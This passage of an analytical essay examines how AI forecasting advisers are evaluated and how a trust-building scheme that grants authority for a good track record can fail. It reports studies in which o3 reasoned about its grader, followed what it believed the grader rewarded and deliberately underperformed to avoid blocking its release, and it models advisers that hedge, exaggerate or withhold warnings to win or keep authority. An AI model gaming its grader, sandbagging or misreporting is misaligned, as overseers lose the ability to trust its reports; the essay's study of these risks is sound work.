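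In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's benchmark for AI forecasters. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from human superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup on August 20, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

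These results come from whole systems, which search for information and often combine several models. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models only the question, without search. Four Claude models, all older than the current ones, had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 for always stating the base rate. The newer version of Claude Opus did slightly worse than the older one. A forecasting record may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would perform with different tools, or how a newer model would perform in the same system.

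### Why the top scorer is overrated

A system can top a ranking because it is good, because it was lucky, or both. Suppose 100 systems are equally good, with a true average Brier score of 0.20, where lower is better, and luck typically shifts each system's result by 0.01. The best of them will score about 0.175 and look clearly better than the others, but on new questions it should score about 0.20 like the rest.

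If the systems do differ in skill, part of the winner's lead is real. With normally distributed skill and luck, the share of the lead that should last is

variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck).

If skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores, the winner should lose half its lead over the average on new questions. Testing more systems produces a winner with a larger lead but doesn't make that lead more reliable. Using more questions makes it more reliable by reducing the role of luck.

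*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, compared 527 sets of forecasts with prediction market prices. After correction for multiple comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. The test was demanding because the prices were ten days newer than the ones the forecasters had seen.

Without the correction, Cassi's system and the median of the human superforecasters did beat the market. Dominus calculates that chance alone would produce about two such results, but takes these two seriously because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. This argument is weak for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because it ranked high on the same leaderboard.

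Luck also affects tournament rankings. Astral Codex Ten reports that one of Preseen's systems came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup but was 40th partway through the summer cup.

Selection can also favor an adviser that ignores the risk of disaster, even if the adviser isn't trying to protect its record. Suppose a developer tests two versions of an adviser on 20 independent questions about possible disasters, each with a 5% chance of happening. One version always says 5%, and the other always says 0%. If even one disaster happens, the version that says 5% scores better. But there is a 36% chance that none of them happen, in which case the version that says 0% gets a perfect score and the developer keeps it.

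### Records made for customers

A developer can also produce an impressive record without changing the model, by choosing how to test it. According to Lee and colleagues, several teams reported in 2024 that their AI systems forecast almost as well as superforecasters. Critics found that some of the tests had too few questions, and that others made the models look better than they were by giving them access to the answers. Those tests asked about events that had happened before the model's training data ended, or let the model find articles written after the outcome.

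Honest teams can make these mistakes, because a disappointing result gives a team more reason to look for errors than a flattering one does. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found important details missing. None of the eight papers on AI agents reported what the systems cost to run.

The choice of comparison also matters. Dominus notes that ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the market price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. A developer could accurately report that its system scored 68 and omit that copying the price would have done better.

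Success stories have a similar problem. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Judging AI forecasters in general from this case would also require knowing how many similar systems lost money, and developers have less reason to talk about losses.

### Models that reason about their grader

The closest AI equivalent to a career-minded adviser is a model that considers how its answers will be graded. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes such reasoning in o3 during training to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. During this training, the share of conduct tests in which o3 mentioned that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also reasoned more about scoring and monitoring in general, including in tests of engineering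 ability.

What a model writes about its grader doesn't prove that the grader affects its behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this directly. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research, used the following method:

1. They wrote fictional articles and textbooks claiming that the grader rewards one style of computer code, while someone else, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
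2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much more often each used the style that it believed the grader rewarded.

Both copies read about both styles, so exposure to a style alone can't explain a difference between the copies. In o3, the tendency to follow the grader grew during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the model showed little preference for either.

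Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether a late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief affected an early version's behavior much less.

A model that thinks about the consequences of its score may also try to lower it. In another of OpenAI's tests, o3 learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its release. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of cases at the end of capabilities training and in 10.8% by the time OpenAI released it.

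Such reasoning seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses it sampled, but that figure includes only reasoning the model wrote out. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, further training reduced written reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing about oversight.

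Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic about a more recent model. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity indicated that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. None of these experiments involved forecasting. They show that a model's behavior can depend on what it believes the grader rewards, but not that AI forecasters already shade their probabilities for this reason.

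### What carries over from human advisers

AI systems show several of the distortions seen in human advisers. Models exaggerate when training rewards it, move toward analysts' opinions when shown them, and flatter users. In simulations, software agents have learned to steer a principal toward options that improve the agents' own scores.

Other distortions in AI advisers are only inferred from economic models and the behavior of human experts. The studies above don't test whether an AI adviser would withhold a warning because a false alarm would damage its credibility, or become more cautious as people came to respect it. A model could withhold warnings without fearing for its credibility. If a developer retrained its system whenever customers complained about a false alarm, the system would learn to give fewer warnings, including correct ones.

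Reputation also works differently for AI systems because it attaches to a brand. According to Astral Codex Ten, this should make AI forecasters easier to trust, since everyone can consult the same well-known product. But a developer can replace the model behind that product overnight, and the product will keep a reputation based on the old model's record.

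## What record-optimizing does to a scheme for building trust in AI advisers

A misleading record does little harm while the adviser handles only small matters. In a trust-building scheme, however, that record is what earns the adviser authority over large ones. The argument for such a scheme has three premises:

1. Low-stakes questions give the adviser a fair test, because outcomes arrive quickly and mistakes are cheap.
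2. A good score shows that the adviser is able and reports honestly.
3. The adviser will behave the same way when the stakes are high.

If all three are true, the principal can safely let the adviser's authority grow with its record.

Several published proposals contain parts of this argument. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* expects an impressive, easily checked track record to help AI forecasting tools win users, though it doesn't say the record should earn them authority. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses letting AI systems do nearly all the work of managing AI risk, including making strategic decisions. It suggests trial runs that start with tasks that aren't high-stakes and gradually turn into real deference. These trial runs are one of several kinds of test it discusses, and it doubts that such testing would provide high levels of assurance.

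In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that trusted AI advisers could help governments and the public decide whether to stop AI systems from rapidly building ever more capable successors. The paper proposes no scoring scheme, and gives the difficulty of validating the advice as one reason for skepticism.

Designs for AI agents that carry out tasks tie authority to track record most explicitly. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) grades an agent's authority from 0 to 4. The agent earns promotion through verified performance over a minimum number of review cycles and loses authority automatically after a verified incident. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) grants autonomy separately for each skill and requires a person to authorize every promotion.

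### Where the argument breaks

Each way of improving a record undermines a particular part of the argument.

| What happens | What no longer holds | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser or its developer chooses easy questions | The test is fair | The score depends on the questions as much as on the adviser |
| The adviser copies the consensus | The score shows ability | The principal could have looked up the consensus |
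| The developer keeps the best scorer of many | The score shows ability | Part of the winner's lead is luck |
| The adviser hedges or exaggerates | The score shows honesty | Small distortions barely affect the score, and some contests reward large ones |
| The adviser steers the decision | Behavior carries over | Minor forecasts rarely change events, but strategic ones do |
| The adviser withholds unwelcome calls | Behavior carries over | Few people mind bad news about a trivial question |

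The third premise is the weakest, because promotion changes the adviser's incentives. An adviser gains little by distorting any one of a thousand small forecasts, but after promotion it may make only a few a year. In the disaster example, an adviser whose reputation rests on one forecast can expect three times as much reputation from hiding a "danger" signal as from reporting it. The same adviser could report every signal honestly during the test and hide warnings after promotion, even if it cares about its reputation just as much as before.

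More low-stakes forecasts can't show whether the adviser will behave the same way at high stakes. Suppose a principal thinks there is an 80% chance that it will. If advisers whose behavior will change forecast just as well at low stakes as those whose behavior won't, the chance is still 80% after 10,000 excellent forecasts.

A record-optimizing adviser produces this failure by continuing to do what improves its record. It needs no plan, unlike an AI system planning a betrayal, which behaves well only until it has enough power to pursue other goals.

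### How long the test has to be

Even if behavior did carry over, the test could promote the wrong adviser. Suppose a government promotes any adviser that makes at least 90 right calls out of 100 in the disaster example, where disaster strikes 10% of the time. The adviser who always says "safe" passes if there are 10 or fewer disasters. The chance of exactly k disasters is

C(100, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(100 − k),

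where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 100. Adding this up for k from 0 to 10 gives 58%.

The adviser who relays every signal is wrong 25% of the time and passes if it makes 10 or fewer mistakes. The same sum, with 0.25 and 0.75 in place of 0.1 and 0.9, gives it a 0.014% chance of passing, about one in 7,000. So the rule usually promotes the adviser who is no use to the government and almost never promotes the useful one. A longer test doesn't help. If the rule required 900 right calls out of 1,000, the adviser who always says "safe" would still pass 53% of the time.

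The better adviser gains a lead in Brier score, but only slowly. The table compares an adviser who always says 10% with one who updates on the signal, saying 25% after "danger" and 3.6% after "safe". The last column shows the updating adviser's lead on each question.

| Signal and outcome | Chance | Penalty for always saying 10% | Penalty for updating | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger", disaster | 7.5% | 0.810 | 0.563 | 0.248 |
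| "Danger", no disaster | 22.5% | 0.010 | 0.063 | −0.053 |
| "Safe", disaster | 2.5% | 0.810 | 0.930 | −0.120 |
| "Safe", no disaster | 67.5% | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Weighted by their chances, these leads average 0.0096, with a standard deviation of 0.074. Over n independent questions, the average lead has a standard error of 0.074/√n. For the lead to equal two standard errors, n has to be

(2 × 0.074 / 0.0096)² ≈ 240.

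After only 100 questions, the better adviser will be ahead about nine times out of ten. Its lead depends heavily on the few disasters it foresees.

Rarer disasters require a much longer test. If they struck 1% of the time and the signal was right 75% of the time, separating the two advisers by two standard errors would take about 2,700 questions. Related questions also provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the questions come in groups of ten, such as ten about the same election, and the leads within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The number of questions must then rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5, from 240 to about 1,300.

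AI could supply the 240 questions this test needs. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* suggests using AI to generate and resolve many forecasting questions, and Han and colleagues' system already picked 500 a day. But the questions a program can resolve automatically mostly have quick, clear answers. Enough of them can establish that an adviser is good at forecasting temperatures or prices. A government that makes one major strategic decision a year would need 240 years to run the same test on those decisions.

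### Gambling for promotion and playing safe afterwards

The promotion rule also gives the adviser a new reason to misreport. Like an adviser with one forecast left before a contract decision, an adviser near a promotion threshold has reason to exaggerate if it is just below and to hedge if it is just above. Having more forecasts left doesn't remove this incentive.

Suppose an adviser has ten independent questions left before a review and believes that each event has a 70% chance of happening. If it says so, it can expect an average Brier penalty of 0.21. To win promotion, however, it needs an average of 0.165 or better on these questions. If it says 70% each time, at least nine of the ten events have to happen, and the chance of that is 15%. If it says 80% each time, eight are enough, because the average penalty is then

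(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16.

The chance that at least eight happen is 38%, so exaggerating more than doubles the adviser's chance of promotion.

Now suppose the adviser already has the authority and will keep it if its average penalty is no worse than 0.255. If it forecasts honestly, it keeps the authority when at least six of the ten events happen, which has an 85% chance. If it says 50% every time, its penalty is guaranteed to be 0.25, so it is certain to keep the authority. The principal then gets ten forecasts that contain no information, even though the adviser has good evidence about every question.

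Adding more levels makes each promotion less valuable, but it also puts the adviser close to a promotion more often. The principal could instead let authority rise linearly with the average score. An adviser that valued each equal increase in authority equally would then have no reason to gamble, since each point of improvement in the score would be worth the same. This is hard to do with strategic decisions, because a power such as ordering an evacuation can't be granted by degrees.

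*Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats authority itself as an incentive, because the agent uses it to act and the system can take it away. Automatic demotion after an incident limits the damage a bad agent can do. But it could also encourage advisers to be cautious in the way Lukyanov and Vlasova predict, because a failed intervention is more likely to count as an incident than a missed opportunity.

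### When a forecast also triggers a decision

A promoted adviser's forecasts may themselves decide whether a plan goes ahead. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyze this situation. In their model, an AI agent wants to take some action and privately knows its chance of success, p. The agent reports a probability r and receives a proper score for it, but the principal also uses r to decide whether to approve the action. With a Brier score, the agent chooses r to maximize

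γ × (chance of approval given r) − β(r − p)²,

where γ is the value of approval to the agent and β is how much it cares about accuracy. Only the ratio γ/β matters, and it can be read as the size of the approval prize, measured in Brier points.

Any rule that makes approval depend on the report, including the principal's best rule, gives the agent a reason to misreport. If the chance of approval rises linearly with the reported probability, agents all shift their Brier-scored reports by the same amount, except near 0 and 100%, and the principal can correct for the shift. But the principal wants to approve every action above its break-even probability and none below it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no linear rule is optimal, provided that the prize isn't too large and that agents' chances of success fall on both sides of break-even.

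The principal can allow for it by setting a higher bar. In their example, the principal breaks even at a 40% chance of success, and the prize is 0.09. If the principal approves every report of at least 40%, an agent with a true chance of just 10% can say 40% at a cost of (0.4 − 0.1)², or 0.09, which is exactly what approval is worth. The principal would then approve many bad actions. The correct bar is the report at which an agent right at break-even would pay the full value of the prize to exaggerate:

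0.4 + √0.09 = 0.7.

Agents below 40% would now lose more by exaggerating than they'd gain, so they report honestly and the principal turns them down. Agents between 40% and 70% all say 70%, and those above 70% report honestly. The principal makes the same decisions as if it could read the agents' beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper score, again if the prize isn't too large, and that the bar doesn't depend on how common good and bad actions are.

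The result is encouraging for a principal that needs only a yes or a no, but less helpful to a government that also has to prepare for failure, because a report of 70% could mean anything from 40% to 70%. Lovén and Tarkoma make this distinction and say that other users of the number need a corrected report.

The principal also has to know how much the agent values approval. If the prize is actually 0.16 and the principal keeps the bar at 70%, every agent with at least a 30% chance of success will get approval. If the prize is 0.04, the principal will turn down good actions with a 40% to 50% chance of success. The principal can't easily discover these errors from outcomes, because the number of observations needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so an exaggeration half as large takes four times as many.

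If the prize for approval is large enough, no minimum forecast will screen out every bad action. With a break-even point of 40%, the most that an agent at break-even can expect to lose by exaggerating is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. If approval is worth more than that, some agents below break-even will also report 100%. The principal can restore the right cutoff by randomly approving only a fraction of the 100% reports, equal to 0.36 divided by the prize. With a prize of 0.72, it would have to reject half of the good actions. Control over a strategic decision is probably worth far more to an AI developer than one forecast's Brier score, so a trust-building scheme may face this problem.

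The model covers a single report, not a record built up over years, and it scores every report whether or not the principal approves the action. In practice, nobody may learn how a rejected plan would have turned out. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that the threat of losing autonomy might partly restore honesty in repeated interactions, but they do not analyze whether it would. The threat could work if the principal would notice the exaggeration. If the principal noticed only failures, the adviser would have a reason to be cautious instead.

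### Trust that is hard to withdraw

A scheme can recover from a mistaken promotion if the principal finds out and takes the authority back. Forethought warns of *trust lock-in*, in which people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust, and its popularity then keeps better tools out. This could happen without malice if a mediocre product arrives early and recommends itself over its rivals because its maker profits from that.

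A trust-building scheme could make this worse by officially endorsing the first adviser to pass its test. Later advisers would need hundreds of scored questions to prove they were better, while the endorsed adviser would already be advising the people who decide whether to hold another test.

Forethought is less worried about forecasting than about tools for conceptual research, because outcomes eventually show whether a forecast was right. It makes an exception for very long-range forecasts, and adds that forecasts may start to influence the events they predict. It thinks AI forecasters would have to be very trusted before this became a serious problem, and that this leaves plenty of time to prepare. But a trust-building scheme is meant to produce that much trust. The adviser's forecasts would start to change events just as it gained authority over the most important ones.

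The damage could also extend beyond one government. Goldhaber hopes that governments with good advisers will reach similar conclusions and be able to coordinate around them. If these governments all chose their advisers by the same tests, the advisers might share the habits those tests reward, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they were right.

### What AI makes easier to check

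The best reply to these problems is that an evaluator can run experiments on an AI adviser that would be impossible with a person. Redwood Research points out that researchers can control what information an AI system has and see what it would have predicted. For example, an evaluator could give copies of an adviser the same evidence about a possible disaster, but tell some that the stakes are trivial and others that they are grave. An adviser that gives a probability of 25% in one case and 15% in the other is letting the stakes affect its forecast. The evaluator could also vary what the copies are told about the consensus, the user's opinion, or how close they are to their next promotion.

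These tests are also fast, because evaluators don't have to wait for outcomes. Suppose a model's answers to the same question typically vary by 5 percentage points from run to run. With 50 runs under each description, an evaluator could detect a shift of 2 points at two standard errors. Detecting a 2-point bias by comparing 25% forecasts with outcomes would take about 1,900 resolved questions.

But the tests detect only inconsistency. An adviser would pass all of them if it always stated the base rate, or if it hid the same evidence at every level of stakes. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are right. And a model may recognize a fictional crisis as a test. Redwood Research assumes that developers have dealt separately with this problem and with scheming, its term for an AI system that pretends to share its developers'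 aims.

Researchers could also test the adviser on past crises. Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, so that researchers can ask them about later events without the models having seen the answers. This would address the third premise more directly than questions about next week's weather. But there are few such crises, and because a forecast about the past can't change what happened, the test wouldn't show whether the adviser would steer a decision.

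Redwood Research also suggests leaving forecasting out of training so that it can serve as a test. If developers never train a system to forecast and then ask it to forecast as well as it can, its accuracy may indicate how hard it tries on unfamiliar work. Once they train it on forecasts, a good score mainly shows that it has learned to get good scores. The records of the most accurate AI forecasters may therefore be the least informative about effort on unfamiliar work, since training on scored forecasts is one way to make them accurate.

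Much strategic work is also hard to score at all. Redwood Research notes that fast AI systems could complete a test project equivalent to years of human work, but that people might need years to judge the result. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to meet agreed standards of competence in each field before they deploy such systems widely. It says that where AI comes to understand a subject better than people do, evaluators will have to judge its reasoning by qualities such as plausibility, testability and consistency. A scheme that relies on scores would not work for those subjects.

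### Compared with having no record

A flawed record may be better or worse than none, depending on how it is scored. In the disaster example, the expected loss per decision is 8.5 with the useful adviser and 10 with the useless one, so a principal who picks between them by flipping a coin can expect to lose 9.25. If both advisers give probabilities and the principal picks the one with the better Brier score after 100 questions, the expected loss falls to about 8.65. But if they give yes-or-no answers and the principal picks the one with the better hit rate, more than 99% of the time it will choose the adviser who always says "safe", and the expected loss rises to about 10.

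Redwood Research argues that the decision to defer to AI advisers should depend on the alternatives, and that deferring could make sense even at considerable risk if waiting were more dangerous. Human advisers have career concerns too, and a government in a crisis may not have time for a better test. Redwood Research also suggests that if strategic judgment is the only ability that nobody can test well enough, people could keep making strategic decisions for a while and let AI systems do the rest, though this would be somewhat slower.

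## Judging advisers by more than their record

An evaluator can look at more than how an adviser's forecasts turned out. Making every adviser answer the same questions stops them from skipping hard ones, and random choice or zero-sum scoring stops them from steering the decision. Each of these methods fixes only one distortion. Others address several at once but create new problems.

### Scoring the recommendation

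Advice usually ends in a recommendation, and an evaluator can score the recommendation instead of the forecast behind it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) describes a *decision-value score*, which is the value of the recommended action to the principal, given what turns out to be true. The adviser receives this score whether or not the principal follows the recommendation.

Suppose the disaster in the earlier example is a flood that threatens a town, and the precaution is to put up barriers. The barriers don't affect how high the river rises, so the town always learns whether it needed them. Recommending the barriers scores −20 every time. Recommending against them scores −100 if the river rises and 0 if it doesn't. An adviser whose evidence points to a 25% chance of flooding expects −20 from recommending the barriers and −25 from recommending against them, so it recommends them.

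This score doesn't penalize an adviser more when a reasonable warning turns out to be a false alarm. It also ranks advisers by usefulness, because on average it matches what the principal would lose by following their advice. But it is as noisy as those losses, so telling two advisers apart takes far more decisions than with the Brier score. An evaluator who treats false alarms as a sign of low ability can also bring back the incentive to keep quiet.

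Della Penna's proof assumes that the adviser has no stake in the decision, and that its report doesn't affect the outcome used for scoring. The second assumption holds for floods but not for an invasion that a precaution would deter. If no invasion comes, the evaluator may conclude there was never any danger. An adviser could then formally recommend against the precaution, but describe the threat so alarmingly that the government takes the precaution anyway. When no invasion follows, the adviser gets a perfect score of 0.

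Della Penna acknowledges that the assumption fails when the principal always follows the advice and sees only how the chosen option turned out. This is common in strategic decisions, and using the score then amounts to paying the adviser for the principal's results.

### Judging the reasoning

An evaluator can also grade the adviser's reasoning, ideally before anyone knows the outcome. Students in Baron and Hershey's study rated a medical decision lower when the patient died, and grading before the outcome is known prevents this bias. An adviser then gets credit for a well-supported warning even if nothing happens, but not for being right for bad reasons. Grading the reasoning is especially useful when there are too few decisions for a meaningful average of the outcomes.

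The risk is that advisers learn to sound convincing. Evaluators may also prefer reasoning that looks familiar. When Wang, Ji and colleagues had language models adjust the analysts' consensus, the forecasts looked more professional but were less accurate. Using an AI judge doesn't remove the problem, since language models tend to favor their own text.

Della Penna calculates how much of this influence a scoring scheme can tolerate. Suppose nobody can observe whether an averted disaster would have happened, so an evaluator has to decide after reading the adviser's report. Let ε be the largest difference between the chance of a given verdict and what it would be with an unbiased evaluator who hadn't read the report. In the worst case, honesty loses

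2 × (range of possible scores) × ε

of its advantage. With the costs in the flood example, the range is 100 and an honest warning is better by only 5. A shift of 2.5 percentage points in the evaluator's verdicts could therefore cancel the whole advantage. Raising the adviser's pay doesn't help, because the reward for influencing the evaluator grows just as fast as the reward for honesty.

Random audits help. The principal can send some cases to an independent evaluator who never sees the adviser's report. If the shift is 5 points, more than half of cases must go to the evaluator for honesty to be the adviser's best policy even in the worst case. The adviser must also be unable to predict or influence which cases are audited, or it will distort its reports only on the others.

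Della Penna also suggests reducing each report to its claims, evidence, assumptions and forecasts before anyone grades it, although this may remove useful nuance. An easy way to test whether style influences an evaluator is to reword a report without changing its facts and see whether the grade changes. Della Penna proposes such experiments but doesn't run them.

### Leaving the verdict to a later evaluator

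Some strategic advice may be too hard for anyone to judge today. The principal could record an AI adviser's recommendation now and agree to have it graded in ten years by the most trusted AI system available then. Until then, forecasters would predict the grade, and their prediction would serve as the adviser's provisional score.

This would reduce the bias toward questions that resolve quickly and give an adviser less reason to please its current principal. But it would also give the adviser a new reason to write whatever forecasters expect the future evaluator to like. The evaluator would also know what happened, and might blame the adviser for bad luck. To judge the decision fairly, the evaluator would need a record of the information available at the time.

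The future evaluator also has to be independent. Della Penna warns that an adviser shouldn't choose the later report used to score it, summarize its own advice for whoever writes that report, or set the standard for comparison. An AI developer that used its next model to grade its current one could easily end up doing all three, and the two models might share the same mistakes.

So far this is only a proposal, but a small version would be possible now. Today's best models could grade advice from a few years ago, and human experts could check the grades.

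### Asking forecasters to predict one another

Many strategic questions never resolve. For example, nobody will learn how many people would have died under a pandemic policy that the government rejected. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster's score depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to be careful and honest should predict its answer by working out the truth.

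Because the evaluator can score forecasts about every option, including rejected ones, an adviser gains nothing by steering the principal toward an option whose outcome is easy to predict. However, the method rewards herding, because forecasters score best when they match the other team's forecast. Suppose a forecaster finds evidence that raises the chance of a war from 10% to 25%. If there is a 50% chance that the other team has found it too, the forecast with the best expected score is 17.5%. If the other team can't have found it, the best-scoring forecast is 10%, which ignores the new evidence.

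Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help when anyone could find the evidence, but an AI adviser that understood something its peers couldn't would still do best by hiding it.

Forecasters could also all settle for the same quick guess, since nobody would gain by being the only one to work harder. In Karger and colleagues' model, a single forecaster known to work hard is enough to prevent this. They mention another risk, that friends on opposite teams will coordinate their answers.

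They tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as vaccinations and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring on a measure that used each participant's full range of estimates. The participants probably had little private information, so the study did little to test the method's main weakness.

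In August 2020, Karger and colleagues also had two teams of proven forecasters estimate US COVID-19 deaths under 13 possible policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but they were both wrong about the number of deaths. Their median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. Later studies supported some of the rankings, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

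In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs. They estimated the average difference at 15%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that scoring people on how well they predict other experts' judgments could also be used to evaluate explanations, questions and ways of reducing risk. But if advisers score well by predicting which explanations other experts will like, they again have an incentive to sound convincing.

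### Counting dull and deleted claims

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a tool that would rate public figures on the reliability of their past statements. They could improve their ratings by making only dull claims or by deleting claims that turned out wrong. Someone who was right in 60 of 100 claims could raise their hit rate to 75% by deleting 20 of the 40 wrong ones.

Forethought tentatively suggests using counter-metrics, additional measures that expose attempts to game the main one. The tool would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It would score vague claims by averaging over their plausible interpretations, so that people could no longer avoid being wrong by being vague.

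An evaluator that keeps its own copies can easily count deletions. An AI developer can get much the same effect as deletion by replacing a model that did badly and starting the new one with a clean record, so the evaluator should keep the old model's results too.

Interest is harder to measure. An evaluator could measure how far the advice is from the consensus, but an adviser could increase that distance by exaggerating. A better measure might be how often the advice changes the principal's decision, and how much better off the principal is as a result. In the disaster example, an adviser who always says 10% never changes the decision, while one who updates on its signal changes it 30% of the time. An adviser could still recommend change for its own sake, so the evaluator would have to count losses as well as benefits. Forethought offers these ideas as design suggestions and does not report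 testing them.

### Checking for contradictions

An evaluator can find some errors without waiting for outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests a model by asking it logically related questions separately and comparing the answers. If the model gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against both at those odds.

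These checks can expose some hedging. An honest adviser in the disaster example gives a 10% chance of disaster overall and expects a "danger" signal 30% of the time. It says 25% after "danger" and 3.6% after "safe". These numbers fit together, because

0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 3.6% ≈ 10%.

If the adviser hedges by saying 15% after "danger", the sum is only 7%, which contradicts the adviser's overall estimate. But an adviser who hides all its evidence and always says 10% is consistent.

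Paleka and colleagues tested a range of models with ten kinds of consistency check. In general, models that contradicted themselves less had better Brier scores. For some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, while others provided little information. Correcting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions didn't make them more accurate, and it didn't improve consistency on checks it hadn't targeted.

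Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return would fall within various ranges. They measured each model's inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its answers. That profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked, while the models' Brier scores for accuracy varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by consistency and accuracy were similar, with a correlation of 0.91, but irrelevant details in the question could increase a model's inconsistency tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a forecaster can be certain of an absurd outcome and still be perfectly consistent.

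Simple checks may no longer distinguish good models, since Yang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested already did very well on two of them. Contradictions can also be a useful place to start reviewing an adviser's reasoning. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports that when a model's forecasts conflicted, examining its reasoning made the corrected forecasts more consistent and more accurate.

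*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalizing models for inconsistency during training. This could make them more useful, but it might also make consistency weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model can learn to avoid contradictions without learning more about the world.

### How much should the adviser know about its scoring?

Advisers respond to what they think the evaluator will see. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, argues that it helps the principal to see the consequences of an expert's action, but that seeing the action itself can make the expert's decisions worse.

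Prat's main example can be told as a choice between intervening in a foreign conflict and staying out, each of which is right half the time. The expert who makes the choice has a 50% chance of being able. If intervention is right, an able expert always realizes it, but if staying out is right, the able expert's evidence is no better than a coin flip. A less able expert's evidence is no better than a coin flip in either case.

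If the evaluator sees only whether the choice was right, the expert should follow the evidence. The choice is then right 62.5% of the time. Success raises the expert's reputation from 50% to 60%, and failure lowers it to 33%.

If the evaluator also sees what the expert chose, and expects honesty, the reputations are as follows:

| Expert's choice | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 67% | 50% |
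| Stay out | 50% | 0% |

If an expert stays out when intervention was right, that proves the expert isn't able. An expert whose evidence favors staying out can expect a reputation of 33% from following it and 56% from intervening anyway. Experts therefore make the same choice whatever their evidence, the choice is right only half the time, and the evaluator learns nothing about their ability.

Hiding the action helps only when one choice is much stronger evidence of ability than the other. If able experts wrongly favored intervention at most 25% of the time, instead of 50%, they could be honest even while the evaluator watched, and the evaluator would learn more by watching. Prat also finds that the more likely the evaluator is to see the consequences, the safer it is to see the action as well, because fear of failure discourages conformity.

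A principal has to read a recommendation to use it, but the people who decide on the adviser's future could see only its total scores until the outcomes are known. Prat notes that Sweden releases the internal recommendations behind a public decision only after the government has implemented that decision. The principal has to commit to such a rule in advance, because looking at the individual recommendations early is most tempting in the cases where it does the most damage.

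Keeping the scoring rule itself secret is harder to defend. A proper score encourages honesty only if the adviser knows how it works or learns it through training. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model that isn't told the rule may do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Forethought also argues that outsiders should be able to audit the method, partly because people with bad ratings will try to discredit it. Marchal and colleagues similarly want people to be able to trace where an AI system's claims came from.

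A published rule is easier to game, but the evaluator can keep secret which cases it will audit. It could choose them with a random number that it commits to in advance and reveals later, so everyone can check that the draw was fair. Forethought also suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time.

### A small trial

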